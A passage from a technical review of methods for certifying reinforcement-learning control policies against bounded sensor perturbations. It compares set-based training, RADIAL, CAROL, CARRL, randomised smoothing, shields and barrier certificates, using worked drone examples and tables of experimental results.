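In the navigation task, the vehicle starts at (3, 3). The obstacle is a square that covers x and y from 1 to 2, so it blocks the straight line to the goal. Each step inside it subtracts an extra point from the reward. The fifth task is Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the earlier attack experiments.

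The comparison includes both versions of set-based training, SA-PC (set-based actor, ordinary critic) and SA-SC (both set-based), and five other methods:

- **Point-based training** is ordinary DDPG with no defence.
- **Naive** is the simpler of two methods by Pattanaik and colleagues. It draws several random readings from the box and trains on the one with the lowest critic estimate.
- **Grad**, their other method, follows the critic's gradient. It tries several step lengths in the harmful direction and keeps the worst reading.
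- **MAD** trains against the maximal action difference attack.
- **RORL** comes from research on learning from recorded data. It smooths the policy and the critic so that similar observations give similar outputs.

The actor and critic networks each have two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Wendl and colleagues trained them for 2,000 episodes with a perturbation radius of 0.1 and repeated the training with five random seeds.

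Their stated training objective assumes that, at each step, the adversary picks the reading with the lowest immediate reward. The evaluation is stricter because it also covers false readings that do little immediate harm but lead to a bad state later.

### From reachable states to a verified return

Verified performance is the proven lower bound on the worst-case return. Wendl and colleagues compute it with the reachability analysis outlined in the previous section, using the MATLAB toolbox CORA to find a set of possible states for each time step.

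In these tasks, the reward is minus a weighted distance from the target (plus the obstacle penalty in navigation). For a box of possible states, the lowest reward is easy to compute, and adding up the discounted values gives the bound:

V = −Σₜ γᵗ · Σᵢ wᵢ · (|cᵢ − sᵢ*| + rᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the centre of the reachable set in coordinate i at time t, and rᵢ is half its width. The target value is sᵢ*, and wᵢ is the weight of that coordinate in the reward. The term in brackets is therefore the greatest distance between the target and any point in the set.

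For example, suppose the drone follows the first hand-written quadrotor policy, a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v, with ε = 0.1, and holds each action for 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that the analysis has established that the drone is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres above its target and nearly at rest.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude z (m) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Speed v (m/s) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Altitude reading | 0.8 | 1.2 |
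| Speed reading | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Action | −0.68 | −0.36 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | −6.61 | −3.41 |
| Speed after 0.1 s | −0.761 | −0.241 |
| Altitude after 0.1 s | 0.857 | 1.093 |

The new altitude range has a centre of 0.975 and a half-width of 0.118, and the new speed range has a centre of −0.501 and a half-width of 0.260. The lowest possible reward is therefore −(0.975 + 0.118) − 0.01 · (0.501 + 0.260), or about −1.10. After discounting at t = 10, this step adds about −1.00 to the verified return.

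The table's result is too wide because it treats the ranges as independent, although a higher drone receives a stronger command to descend. A zonotope represents this dependence and narrows the altitude range to 0.865–1.085 and the speed range to −0.70 to −0.30. A neural network policy would add more over-approximation at its ReLU units.

The formula printed in the paper is slightly different because it takes the half-width of the coordinates' weighted sum instead of adding up their half-widths. For a box the two are equal, but the printed formula can give too small a value when errors in two coordinates offset each other. For example, if the navigation vehicle could be anywhere on the line from (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.1), the lowest reward would be −0.2, but the printed formula gives zero. The difference is tiny for the 1D quadrotor and the pendulum because speed has a weight of only 0.01.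 Any error would raise the scores of agents with large reachable sets the most, so it is unlikely to explain the set-based agents' lead.

### Results on the four verified tasks

Wendl and colleagues plot verified performance against the perturbation radius used in testing. As the radius grows, both set-based methods do better than point-based training, Naive and Grad on every task. CORA could verify set-based agents at radii up to nine times larger. (The paper's abstract makes this comparison with standard reinforcement learning, and its main text with the other methods in general.)

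In the navigation task, some simulated trajectories of the point-based agent hit the obstacle, while CORA proved that the set-based agent avoids it. This is stronger evidence than a gap between two verified returns, because the collisions show that the point-based agent is actually unsafe.

On the 1D quadrotor, agents trained with Naive or Grad had higher returns than point-based agents under the attacks these methods were designed for, but about the same verified performance. Wendl and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have been weak because they depend on the critic, as Zhang and colleagues had pointed out.

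SA-PC performed best at large radii and worst at small ones. SA-SC roughly matched point-based training at small radii. At larger radii, its performance depended on ω, the weight that divides the penalty between the action set and the critic's interval. With ω = 0.5 it came close to SA-PC, and with ω = 0 its verified performance fell faster. A set-based version of TD3, a later algorithm related to DDPG, gave similar results on the 1D quadrotor.

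Set-based agents were also much faster to verify. In CORA, verification took 1.99 seconds for a set-based agent and 423.45 seconds for one trained without sets. Wendl and colleagues compared verification times in four tools and found the advantage was not specific to CORA.

Much of this saving comes at the price of slower training. The table gives the training time in seconds per ten epochs.

| Task | Point-based | Naive | Grad | MAD | SA-PC | SA-SC |
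|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 1.58 | 2.10 | 1.98 | – | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.02 | – | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 2.35 | 2.89 | 2.84 | – | 4.35 | 12.43 |
| Hopper | 44.70 | 58.88 | 69.97 | 134.07 | 343.56 | – |

SA-PC, the faster set-based method, took less than twice as long as point-based training on the small tasks. On Hopper, the one task that resembles a real robot, it took 7.7 times as long as point-based training and 2.6 times as long as MAD. Wendl and colleagues call the increase on Hopper moderate, but at that rate 2,000 epochs would take about 19 hours, compared with two and a half for point-based training.

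### Hopper, with attacks instead of proofs

Wendl and colleagues know of no tool that can compute reachable sets for locomotion tasks such as Hopper. They point out that this limits verification but not their training method, which ran on Hopper without difficulty. They instead compared the agents by their worst returns over 50 simulated trajectories under the MAD attack and 200 under random noise. SA-PC agents did better than the others under both.

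These results come from sampled attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the worst-case return. MAD also favours SA-PC, because it searches for the largest change in the action, which SA-PC's penalty limits. Robust SARSA had done far more damage than MAD to an ordinary Hopper policy, but Wendl and colleagues did not report a comparable attack.

SA-PC's worst returns were higher even without noise, when only the starting position varied. Its agents may have learned a steadier gait. That would be a benefit, but the possibility makes it harder to tell how much of their advantage under attack comes from resistance to false readings.

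### Robustness or ease of bounding

A verified return can be poor because an attack really does reduce the return that far, or because the enclosure is so loose that the proof fails. Wendl and colleagues' scores do not separate these causes. This may not matter much to someone who needs a certificate, because an agent without a proof is unusable whatever the reason. But it does matter for the claim that adversarial training leaves agents less robust.

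Using CORA for both set-based training and evaluation makes the problem worse. Wendl and colleagues implemented set-based training in CORA to minimise the size of zonotope enclosures. CORA then scores the trained agents using the same kind of enclosure, which no other method in the comparison was designed to keep small.

They answer that the penalty shrinks the true set of outputs as well as the excess around it. This must be true to some extent, because an enclosure can't become very small unless the set inside it does too. The tools also agree with each other, so the result doesn't depend on the details of one program. However, all of these tools compute enclosures, and they all have difficulty with a network whose units could be on or off over much of the box. Their shared failure to verify an agent therefore doesn't show that an attack on it exists.

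The 1D quadrotor has only two state variables, so a program could divide the altitudes and speeds into a fine grid and compute a nearly optimal attacker by the repeated sweeps described in the theory section. Comparing the return under that attacker with the verified return would show how much of each agent's score was excess.

The baselines also omit methods that train on certified bounds, such as RADIAL, so the experiments can't show whether set-based training is better than a simpler method that also covers the whole box. Alternating training with a learned adversary, as in SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, is missing as well. Naive and Grad date from 2017, and later attacks are far stronger. The results support only the conclusion that set-based training makes small policies easier to verify than training on these particular attacks does.

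### A robot arm with a shifted camera

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured enclosure width and attack strength on the same policies, so the two effects can be separated. They studied a simulated robot arm that works from camera images. If a camera moves slightly on its mount, the same scene looks different, which may change how the arm moves.

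The arm learns by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Its main task is to put a black bowl in a drawer and close it. The images pass through a large, fixed vision network and are then compressed to 32 numbers. A small policy network turns these numbers, along with the arm's own position and a description of the task, into the next ten movements. Passing sets through the vision network would make the enclosures too wide to be useful, so Huang and colleagues apply set-based training only from the 32 numbers onward.

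The size of the input set was chosen by shifting the camera at random by up to one degree and one millimetre in each direction. These shifts changed the 32 numbers by at most 0.240 in about 95% of cases, so training used a box that extends 0.240 either way.

The comparison covered four ways of continuing to train the same policy, with three random seeds each. The first used only the demonstrations. The second also trained the policy to act the same on normal and shifted images. The third, adversarial training, ran projected gradient descent inside the box, with 40 steps from each of four starting points, and penalised the largest change in action it found. The fourth, set-based training, penalised the width of the whole enclosure.

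The main result is a probabilistic guarantee. For each of 200 starting positions, Huang and colleagues drew one random camera shift and recorded the largest change in action across 16 moments of the task. For a 99% guarantee, the method uses the 199th smallest of the 200 recorded values as the radius. If a new starting position and camera shift come from the same distributions, the change in action will stay below this radius with at least 99% probability. In tests on 100 new starting positions, the change stayed below the radius 99% to 100% of the time.

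The guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses the worst camera shift. It also applies only to individual steps, because the experiment compares actions at fixed moments and does not follow the arm after it takes a different action.

The table shows the median of the three seeds. The last two columns are for the box of radius 0.240, for which Huang and colleagues computed an enclosure and ran a stronger attack with 50 starting points and 100 steps.

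| Training | 99% radius | Enclosure half-width | Largest change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.191 | 650 | 0.62 |
| Consistency between images | 0.201 | 653 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial | 0.138 | 483 | 0.40 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

The set-based policy looks about 190 times more robust than the adversarially trained one when judged by the enclosures alone, but about 2.5 times more robust under the strongest attack. The true ratio is unknown because the attack may have missed worse cases, but most of the 190-fold gap is probably due to the set-based network being easier to bound. The 2.5-fold difference is still good evidence for set-based training, because the set-based policy withstood this attack better than the policy trained on the same type of attack.

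The size of that advantage is uncertain. Adversarial and set-based training used the same adaptive penalty, which stops growing once the measured change falls below a target. An attack finds much smaller changes than an enclosure allows for, so if both methods also used the same target, the penalty did much less to push adversarial training towards a steadier policy. One of the three adversarially trained policies also failed the requirement of at least 85% success with and without camera shifts. On the other two seeds, the adversarially trained policy's 99% radius was 1.22 and 1.48 times that of the set-based policy.

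Even the set-based enclosures are loose, about 16 times as large as the change the attack found. Huang and colleagues also derived a 99% radius from enclosures sized to each camera shift. For set-based training, its median was about 1.9, compared with 0.111 when they measured the actions directly, so they use the measured radius as their main result. The fixed box also did not always cover the camera shifts in the test, and on one seed it covered only 76% of the starting positions.

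### Image classifiers that withstand attacks but fail the verifier

The gap between robustness measured by attacks and robustness that can be proved is largest in Koller and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers. Their adversarial baseline was TRADES, which trains on ordinary images and penalises the largest change in output that an attack finds. They also tested interval bound propagation and SABR, both described in the previous section. They trained the same six-layer network with each method and averaged the scores over the best three of five runs.

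Each cell lists the percentages of test images that the network classifies correctly without attack, classifies correctly under projected gradient descent, and provably classifies correctly, in that order. MNIST and SVHN contain images of digits, while CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain photographs of objects in 10 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Dataset, perturbation radius | TRADES | Interval bounds | SABR | Set-based |
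|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1 / 19.8 / 0 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

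On MNIST, the attack failed on 98.4% of images for the TRADES network, but the verifier could not certify any of them. The network could therefore be robust on anywhere from 0% to 98.4% of images.

The zero depends partly on the verifier and the radius. Koller and colleagues chose a fast method that passes one zonotope through the network and never splits the problem. It takes about 30 minutes for 10,000 MNIST images, while exact methods can take up to 34 hours. They found that the largest radius at which the fast method could certify each image averaged about 0.07 for TRADES and 0.18 to 0.19 for the other three methods, so the table's radius of 0.1 falls between them.

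On MNIST, the enclosures of the TRADES network's outputs were about 150 times larger than those of the set-based network. But the TRADES network had the smallest Lipschitz constant of the four networks, by a factor of more than 10,000. This constant limits how fast a network's output can change, and Koller and colleagues think its small value explains why the TRADES network withstands attacks so well.

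In the table, set-based training certified the most images only on MNIST. Interval bound propagation did better on SVHN, and SABR did better on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where set-based training certified almost nothing. However, these interval methods were less accurate, both with and without attacks. The control experiments lack a baseline trained on certified bounds, and it is quite possible that one would also match set-based training on the quadrotor.

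### The cost in ordinary performance

A policy that responds less to false readings usually also responds less to true ones. Suppose the drone starts at rest one metre above its target, with accurate sensors. Under the policy a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v, it reaches the target in about 1.4 seconds. Under a = −0.02 − 0.125z − 0.15v, it makes almost the same movement at half the speed and takes about 2.8 seconds. False readings with ε = 0.1 can change the slower policy's action by at most 0.0275, compared with 0.08 for the faster one. By SA-PC's measure that is an improvement, but the drone spends twice as long away from its target.

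On the 1D quadrotor, Wendl and colleagues found that the SA-PC agent had the smallest reachable sets at a test radius of 0.15 but moved more slowly and reached the target later. Increasing the weight of SA-PC's penalty improved verified performance at large radii and reduced it slightly at radii near zero, so they chose a weight of 0.1 as a compromise. SA-PC may therefore be the wrong choice for a drone with accurate sensors. SA-SC avoids most of the performance loss, if the designer can accept the longer training.

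Koller and colleagues measured the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a smaller, three-layer network. The weight τ sets how much the loss depends on the size of the enclosure.

| τ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 50.8% | 32.0% |
| 0.01 | 59.3% | 50.4% | 39.6% |
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 47.9% | 41.6% |
| 0.3 | 45.6% | 41.3% | 36.1% |

Up to τ = 0.1, a stronger penalty increased certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof), but the network classified fewer images correctly both with and without attacks. The accuracy lost to the attack shrank from 10.6 to 7.0 percentage points. At τ = 0.3, certified accuracy fell too, because the verifier can't certify an image that the network misclassifies.

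For the robot arm, the effect of set-based training varied by task. Huang and colleagues trained policies for ten tasks, with one seed each, and compared set-based training with a baseline that used only slightly rotated and shifted training images. Set-based training roughly halved the 99% radius in the median task. Without camera shifts, however, its success rate was lower in six tasks, higher in three and equal in one. On the task of putting a tin of soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket, the radius fell from 0.430 to 0.084, but the success rate also fell, from 78% to 48%. On the bowl-and-drawer task, which had gone well in the main experiment, the radius here was slightly larger with set-based training (0.293) than with the baseline (0.250).

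Only three of the ten set-based policies and one of the baseline policies reached 85% success both with and without camera shifts. The small radii on the other tasks are therefore hard to interpret, because a policy can be very consistent and still fail. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues applied set-based training to the 1,024 numbers from the vision network without compressing them first. Training reached the small enclosures they had asked for, but the best policy succeeded in only half of its attempts, and at the tighter targets the arm never completed the task.

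## Other ways to certify a policy

Set-based training is one of several methods that train a policy on certified bounds. Other methods do not change training and get their guarantee from how the policy chooses actions, from random noise added to its observations, or from a safety layer around it. Their guarantees differ widely, and many of the proofs cover only a single decision or a very small system.

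### Certified bounds in the training loss

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADIAL, which adds a term to the ordinary training loss. RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to bound every output of the network over the box of allowed observations, and the added term penalises bounds that allow a bad action.

For an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions, the network outputs an estimated return Q for each action, and the agent takes the highest. If a is the chosen action and y is an alternative, the penalty is

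max(0, Q(a) − Q(y)) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + η).

Q_high and Q_low are the upper and lower bounds over the box, and the margin η is half of Q(a) − Q(y).

Suppose a drone can climb, hold or descend. Holding has a value of 10 and a lower bound of 8.5. Climbing has a value of 6 and an upper bound of 7.5, which proves for this step that no allowed reading can make the drone prefer climbing to holding. The penalty is still 4 · 1 = 4, because the gap of 1 between the two bounds is smaller than the margin of 2. Descending has a value of 9.8 and an upper bound of 11, so a false reading might well make the drone descend. The penalty for this is 0.2 · 2.6 = 0.52, which is small because the network gives descending almost the same value as holding.

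In the version for continuous actions, training uses the lowest probability that the bounds allow for an action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for one that turned out worse.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling RADIAL a "certified defence", the usual name for such methods, because it gives no certificates on unseen data. They trained agents on Atari games, simulated robots and ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, using between a tenth and a half of the computation SA-Reg needs. In the attack experiments described earlier, RADIAL lost almost none of its return on HalfCheetah but most of it on Walker2d.

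Oikarinen and colleagues also proposed a score for a whole episode, Greedy Worst-Case Reward. Following every action that the bounds allow takes far too long, so they followed only the one with the lowest estimated value at each step. The score was often close to the result of the full calculation, but it is not a bound, because a greedy choice can miss harm that builds up slowly, as the quadrotor's oscillation does.

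*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) extended the bounds to sequences of decisions. Its method, CAROL, learns a neural network model of the environment along with the policy. CAROL passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn to compute a lower bound on the total reward. Training aims to keep this bound within a set distance of the reward the policy earns when there is no attack.

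They illustrate the calculation with a system whose state starts at 1. The policy's action equals its reading of the state, which may be off by 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that sum plus random noise that averages zero.

| Quantity (leaving out the noise) | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Reading and action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
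| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The expected total is therefore between 4 and 8, compared with 6 when the readings are accurate. An adversary that understates both readings by 0.5 reduces the expected total to exactly 4, so the lower bound is tight in this case.

With a learned model, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. If R̂ is the average lower bound over N sampled runs of T steps, the expected return R under the strongest adversary satisfies

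R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)·C

with probability at least 1 − δ. Var is the variance of the bound between runs, C is a constant, and δ_E is the probability that the model's error at a step exceeds its stated limit. The theorem also assumes that the environment's randomness is normally distributed.

Yang and colleagues used δ_E = 0.1 in their experiments, which makes the last term 65% of C after ten steps and 88% after twenty. The certified scores they plot are values of R̂, before either deduction.

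These scores are for a perturbation radius of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the radii used in training. Even so, CAROL gave no good bound for Ant once the horizon reached 10 steps, or for HalfCheetah at 20. Full episodes on these robots last up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's bounds were still better than those for RADIAL and SA-Reg policies, which are trained on one step at a time. Under the maximal action difference attack at the full training radius, CAROL's return on Ant fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, but SA-Reg's return under the same attack was similar, at 5,327.

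### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, an algorithm that changes how an agent chooses actions without changing its trained network. If a reading can be off by up to ε, the true state is within ε of it. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all these possible states and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

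Suppose that, at the reading, holding has a value of 8 and descending 7, so an ordinary agent holds. But over the whole box, the value of holding could be from 3 to 9, and the value of descending from 6 to 7.5. CARRL descends, because descending has a guaranteed value of 6 and holding only 3. It also certifies that descending gives up at most 9 − 6 = 3, since the best action for the true state has a value of at most 9.

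These bounds apply to the network's outputs, which are estimates of the optimal Q-values. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to those values. Even optimal Q-values describe the return only when all later readings are accurate, so the certificate does not cover an attack that continues. The method also needs a finite list of actions.

The evidence for better performance is experimental. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first paper on CARRL, reports that an ordinary agent balanced a pole on a cart for 199 of 200 steps without noise and 141 with random noise. With the same noise, CARRL balanced it for 180. The noise went up to 0.25, but CARRL allowed for errors of only 0.05, so about four in five sensor errors fell outside the range its bounds covered. For the Atari game Pong, CARRL enumerates the possible true states and runs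 the network on them, according to the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021).

For sensors with normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. That percentage applies to a single reading. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 consecutive readings all stay within ε is below 1%.

Pessimistic Q-learning uses the same rule but also uses earlier readings. If the altimeter shows 1.0 metres and ε is 0.1, the drone is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres above its target. In the reachability example from the previous section, the drone must then be between 0.857 and 1.093 metres a tenth of a second later. If the next reading is 1.05, the true altitude must also be between 0.95 and 1.15, which leaves 0.95 to 1.093. The agent takes the action with the best worst-case value over this smaller set.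 It uses the same worst case to compute its training targets.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (November 2026) separated these two uses of the worst case in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They trained one set of Q-values with pessimistic targets and another with ordinary targets, both on attacked observations, and tested each with the worst-case rule and the ordinary greedy rule. The main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching a gold cell, −10 for a bomb and −1 for every other move. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell. The table gives mean returns over 500 random seeds, and the last column uses each seed's worst result across 21 trained attackers and the no-attack case.

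| Training targets | Rule when acting | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no attacks | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule used to choose actions. Switching to the worst-case rule improved the result on 90% of seeds with pessimistic Q-values and on 76% with ordinary ones. The averages on this grid support the conclusion less clearly. With ordinary targets, switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule gains 102 points, and then switching to pessimistic targets gains another 104. But pessimistic targets do not help without the worst-case rule.

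The support is stronger in a continuous version of the grid, where attackers trained or tuned against each agent reduced ordinary Q-learning's return to about −20, while the full pessimistic method's return stayed positive. In a smaller test with five seeds, agents trained with ordinary targets did at least as well as pessimistic ones when both used the worst-case rule. A designer therefore can't save computation by training pessimistically and then deploying the greedy rule.

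The rule can greatly reduce performance when nobody attacks. On the 5 × 5 grid, about 70% of unattacked episodes with the full method ran to the 1,000-step limit, because the possible positions so often included a cell next to the bomb. The reduction was much smaller on the continuous grid, where the return without attack was 3.7 instead of 4.1.

None of these returns is a guarantee. On the small grid, the full method averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true position and −435 against attackers that also saw the agent's set of possible positions. In the continuous tasks, this set is guaranteed to contain the true state, but the program checks the Q-values at only 9 or 16 points in it, so it can miss the minimum.

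### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds fresh noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. An attacker can then only shift the centre of the noise. If the noise is large compared with the shift, the policy receives almost the same distribution of observations with and without the attack, so the probability of a successful episode can't change much.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this precise for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability p when there is no attack. Under any allowed attack, its success probability is at least

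Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the readings. The difficulty in the proof is that an attacker can adapt to what has happened so far. The paper shows that the worst case is no worse than spending the whole budget on a single reading at the first step.

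For example, an episode for the quadrotor could start with the drone at rest on its target and count as a success if the drone stays within one metre of the target for three seconds. The policy would choose a new action every 0.1 seconds.

1. Simulate 1,000 episodes, adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each altitude and speed reading. Suppose that all of them succeed.
2. By the 3/n rule from the theory section, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence.
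3. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can change 60 readings (two at each of 30 steps) by up to 0.1 each. This gives B = 0.1 · √60 ≈ 0.77 and B/σ ≈ 1.55.
4. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. Subtracting 1.55 leaves 1.20, and Φ(1.20) is about 0.88.

So with 95% confidence, the noisy policy succeeds at least 88% of the time against every attacker in the box. The simulation contained no attacks. Its samples were used to estimate one probability, and the formula extends the result to all the attackers. A thousand failed attacks would not support such a guarantee, because they are not random draws from a known distribution.

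Running 100,000 episodes without a failure would raise the bound to about 99.3%, but the noise level matters more. With σ = 0.1, B/σ is 7.7 and the bound from 1,000 episodes is practically zero, while too much noise makes the drone fly badly. Long episodes also weaken the bound, because the budget grows with the square root of the number of readings. Over 1,000 steps, the same ε gives B/σ ≈ 8.9, and the bound is again too low to be useful.

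The certificate holds only for the policy with noise added, and only if the attacker cannot predict that noise. It requires no equations for the system, but the test episodes must be run under the same conditions as deployment.

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) certify individual actions as well as total reward. For actions, they average the Q-values over the noise and compare the best two. If these are 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, no perturbation with a total size below (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.4)) ≈ 0.27 can change the action. For rewards, they either bound how fast the average reward can change with the perturbation or search through the action changes that an attacker could cause. They tested policies on two Atari games, a highway driving task and the pole-balancing task.

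In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the mean total reward directly. They measure how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy observations, then solve a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest mean reward compatible with that distance. The method also covers other measures of perturbation size and attacks on the actions. They report that it certifies higher rewards than earlier methods, with less computation.

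A policy can have a high mean return and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) therefore extends ReCePS to risk-averse objectives. It replaces the mean with (1/β)·ln E[exp(β·return)], which gives bad outcomes more weight when β is negative. A policy that returns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and zero in the other has a mean of 90. With β = −0.05, it scores only about 45, while a policy that always returns 80 scores 80. In the paper's experiments, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large perturbation budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious.

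### Shields, barrier functions and wrappers

A safety layer leaves the policy unchanged but can override its actions. A shield checks each proposed action against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that would break the rule. The related Simplex design switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a safety violation. The safety guarantee then doesn't depend on the neural network being reliable, provided that the shield is correct and has accurate information. If the drone's altimeter may be off by 0.1 metres, a shield that keeps the drone one metre above the ground has to act at a reading of 1.1 metres or higher. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields for reinforcement learning mainly in small, discrete environments.

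A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. A trajectory from a starting state can then never enter the region where B is positive.

The first hand-written quadrotor policy, a = −0.02 − 0.5z − 0.3v, has a simple one if it updates continuously:

B(z, v) = 8z² + 2zv + v² − 0.7.

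Suppose the drone starts at rest on its target, where B is −0.7, and an altitude error of 0.35 metres or more is unsafe. At such an error, B is at least 7 · 0.35² − 0.7 ≈ 0.16. The rate of change of B is −10z² − 4v² + 2(z + v)w, where w is the unwanted acceleration, at most 0.81 m/s² in either direction when ε = 0.1. Wherever B is zero, this rate is negative for every allowed w, so B cannot rise from −0.7 to above zero. Therefore no sequence of false readings can push the drone 0.35 metres from its target. This bound is loose, since the true worst case over three seconds is about 0.18 metres, but it holds for all time.

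For more complicated systems, finding B usually means training a neural network on sampled states, checking the three conditions with a verifier, and training again if the check fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* combines these steps. Its method encloses the values of B over the unsafe and starting sets. It then splits the state space repeatedly, discards the parts where B can't be zero, and encloses B's rate of change in the rest. The loss adds up the violations of the three conditions that these enclosures allow, so training can stop with a proof when the loss reaches zero, whereas set-based training of a policy has no such stopping point.

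This method found a valid certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with up to nine state variables. On one system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while the competing tool FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was much faster on some other systems. The method's success also depended on choosing a suitable network for each system, and the wrong choice often failed completely. All 13 systems have known equations and no sensor errors. To certify a learned policy, the program would also have to compute bounds on the policy's outputs, including its responses to false readings.

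A control barrier function uses the same idea at run time, changing any action that would let the system cross the barrier. This gives strong guarantees when the function comes from known equations. Marzari and colleagues point out that if the function is itself a neural network, verifying that network becomes a new problem of the same kind.

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, start from a controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there, though not very efficiently. Their wrapper switches between this fallback and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, it evaluates the policy's critic once and draws one random number to decide which controller acts. Malaniya and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about the fallback, the combination also reaches the goal region and stays there. In four simulated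 environments, it reached the goal in every observed run.

The wrapper needs no model of the system, but someone must already have proved that the fallback works. The guarantee covers only reaching the goal, so the system may break safety limits on the way. A shield would prevent that. The guarantee also assumes that the state is known, so it does not cover false observations.

### Verification after ordinary safe training

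The last route is to train a policy with a standard safety method and verify it afterwards. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot that must cross an arena with eight obstacles. Its method, VIA, limits the average number of steps spent too close to an obstacle in the worst 10% of episodes. Training does not account for bounded sensor errors.

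After training, the tool POLAR computes bounds on the speed and turning commands that the policy could give if each input is off by up to 0.01. A program then takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each command and simulates the nine combinations for one control interval. If none leads to a collision, the state counts as safe. He et al. state that only the bounds on the commands are formally guaranteed, while the collision check is a sampled test of one step.

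In simulation, the VIA policy reached its goal in 98.3% of runs, and 99.1% of the states it visited passed the check. He and colleagues argue that this check reveals risks that don't show up in average cost. The competing method RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52), but a smaller share of its states passed (97.4%).

However, the pass rate is a poor guide to crashes. A policy trained with no safety constraint collided in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for RCPO, yet it had the higher pass rate, at 98.4% of states. When He and colleagues ran VIA on a physical robot, 99.2% of states passed, but the robot collided in 8% of trials. Even in the trials that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed. A few bad states are enough to cause a crash, and a check that looks one step ahead can fail to detect that a crash is approaching.

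The policy had 26 inputs and hidden layers of 26 neurons, a size chosen so that POLAR could handle it. Checking each state still took about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow to do while the robot is moving.

### The routes compared

Every method in the table that proves a worst-case guarantee for a whole trajectory needs a model of the system. The last row shows set-based policy training for comparison.

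| Route | What it guarantees | Horizon | System model needed? | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the loss (RADIAL) | Proof that the action stays the same, at states where the bounds don't overlap | One step | No | Atari and ProcGen games |
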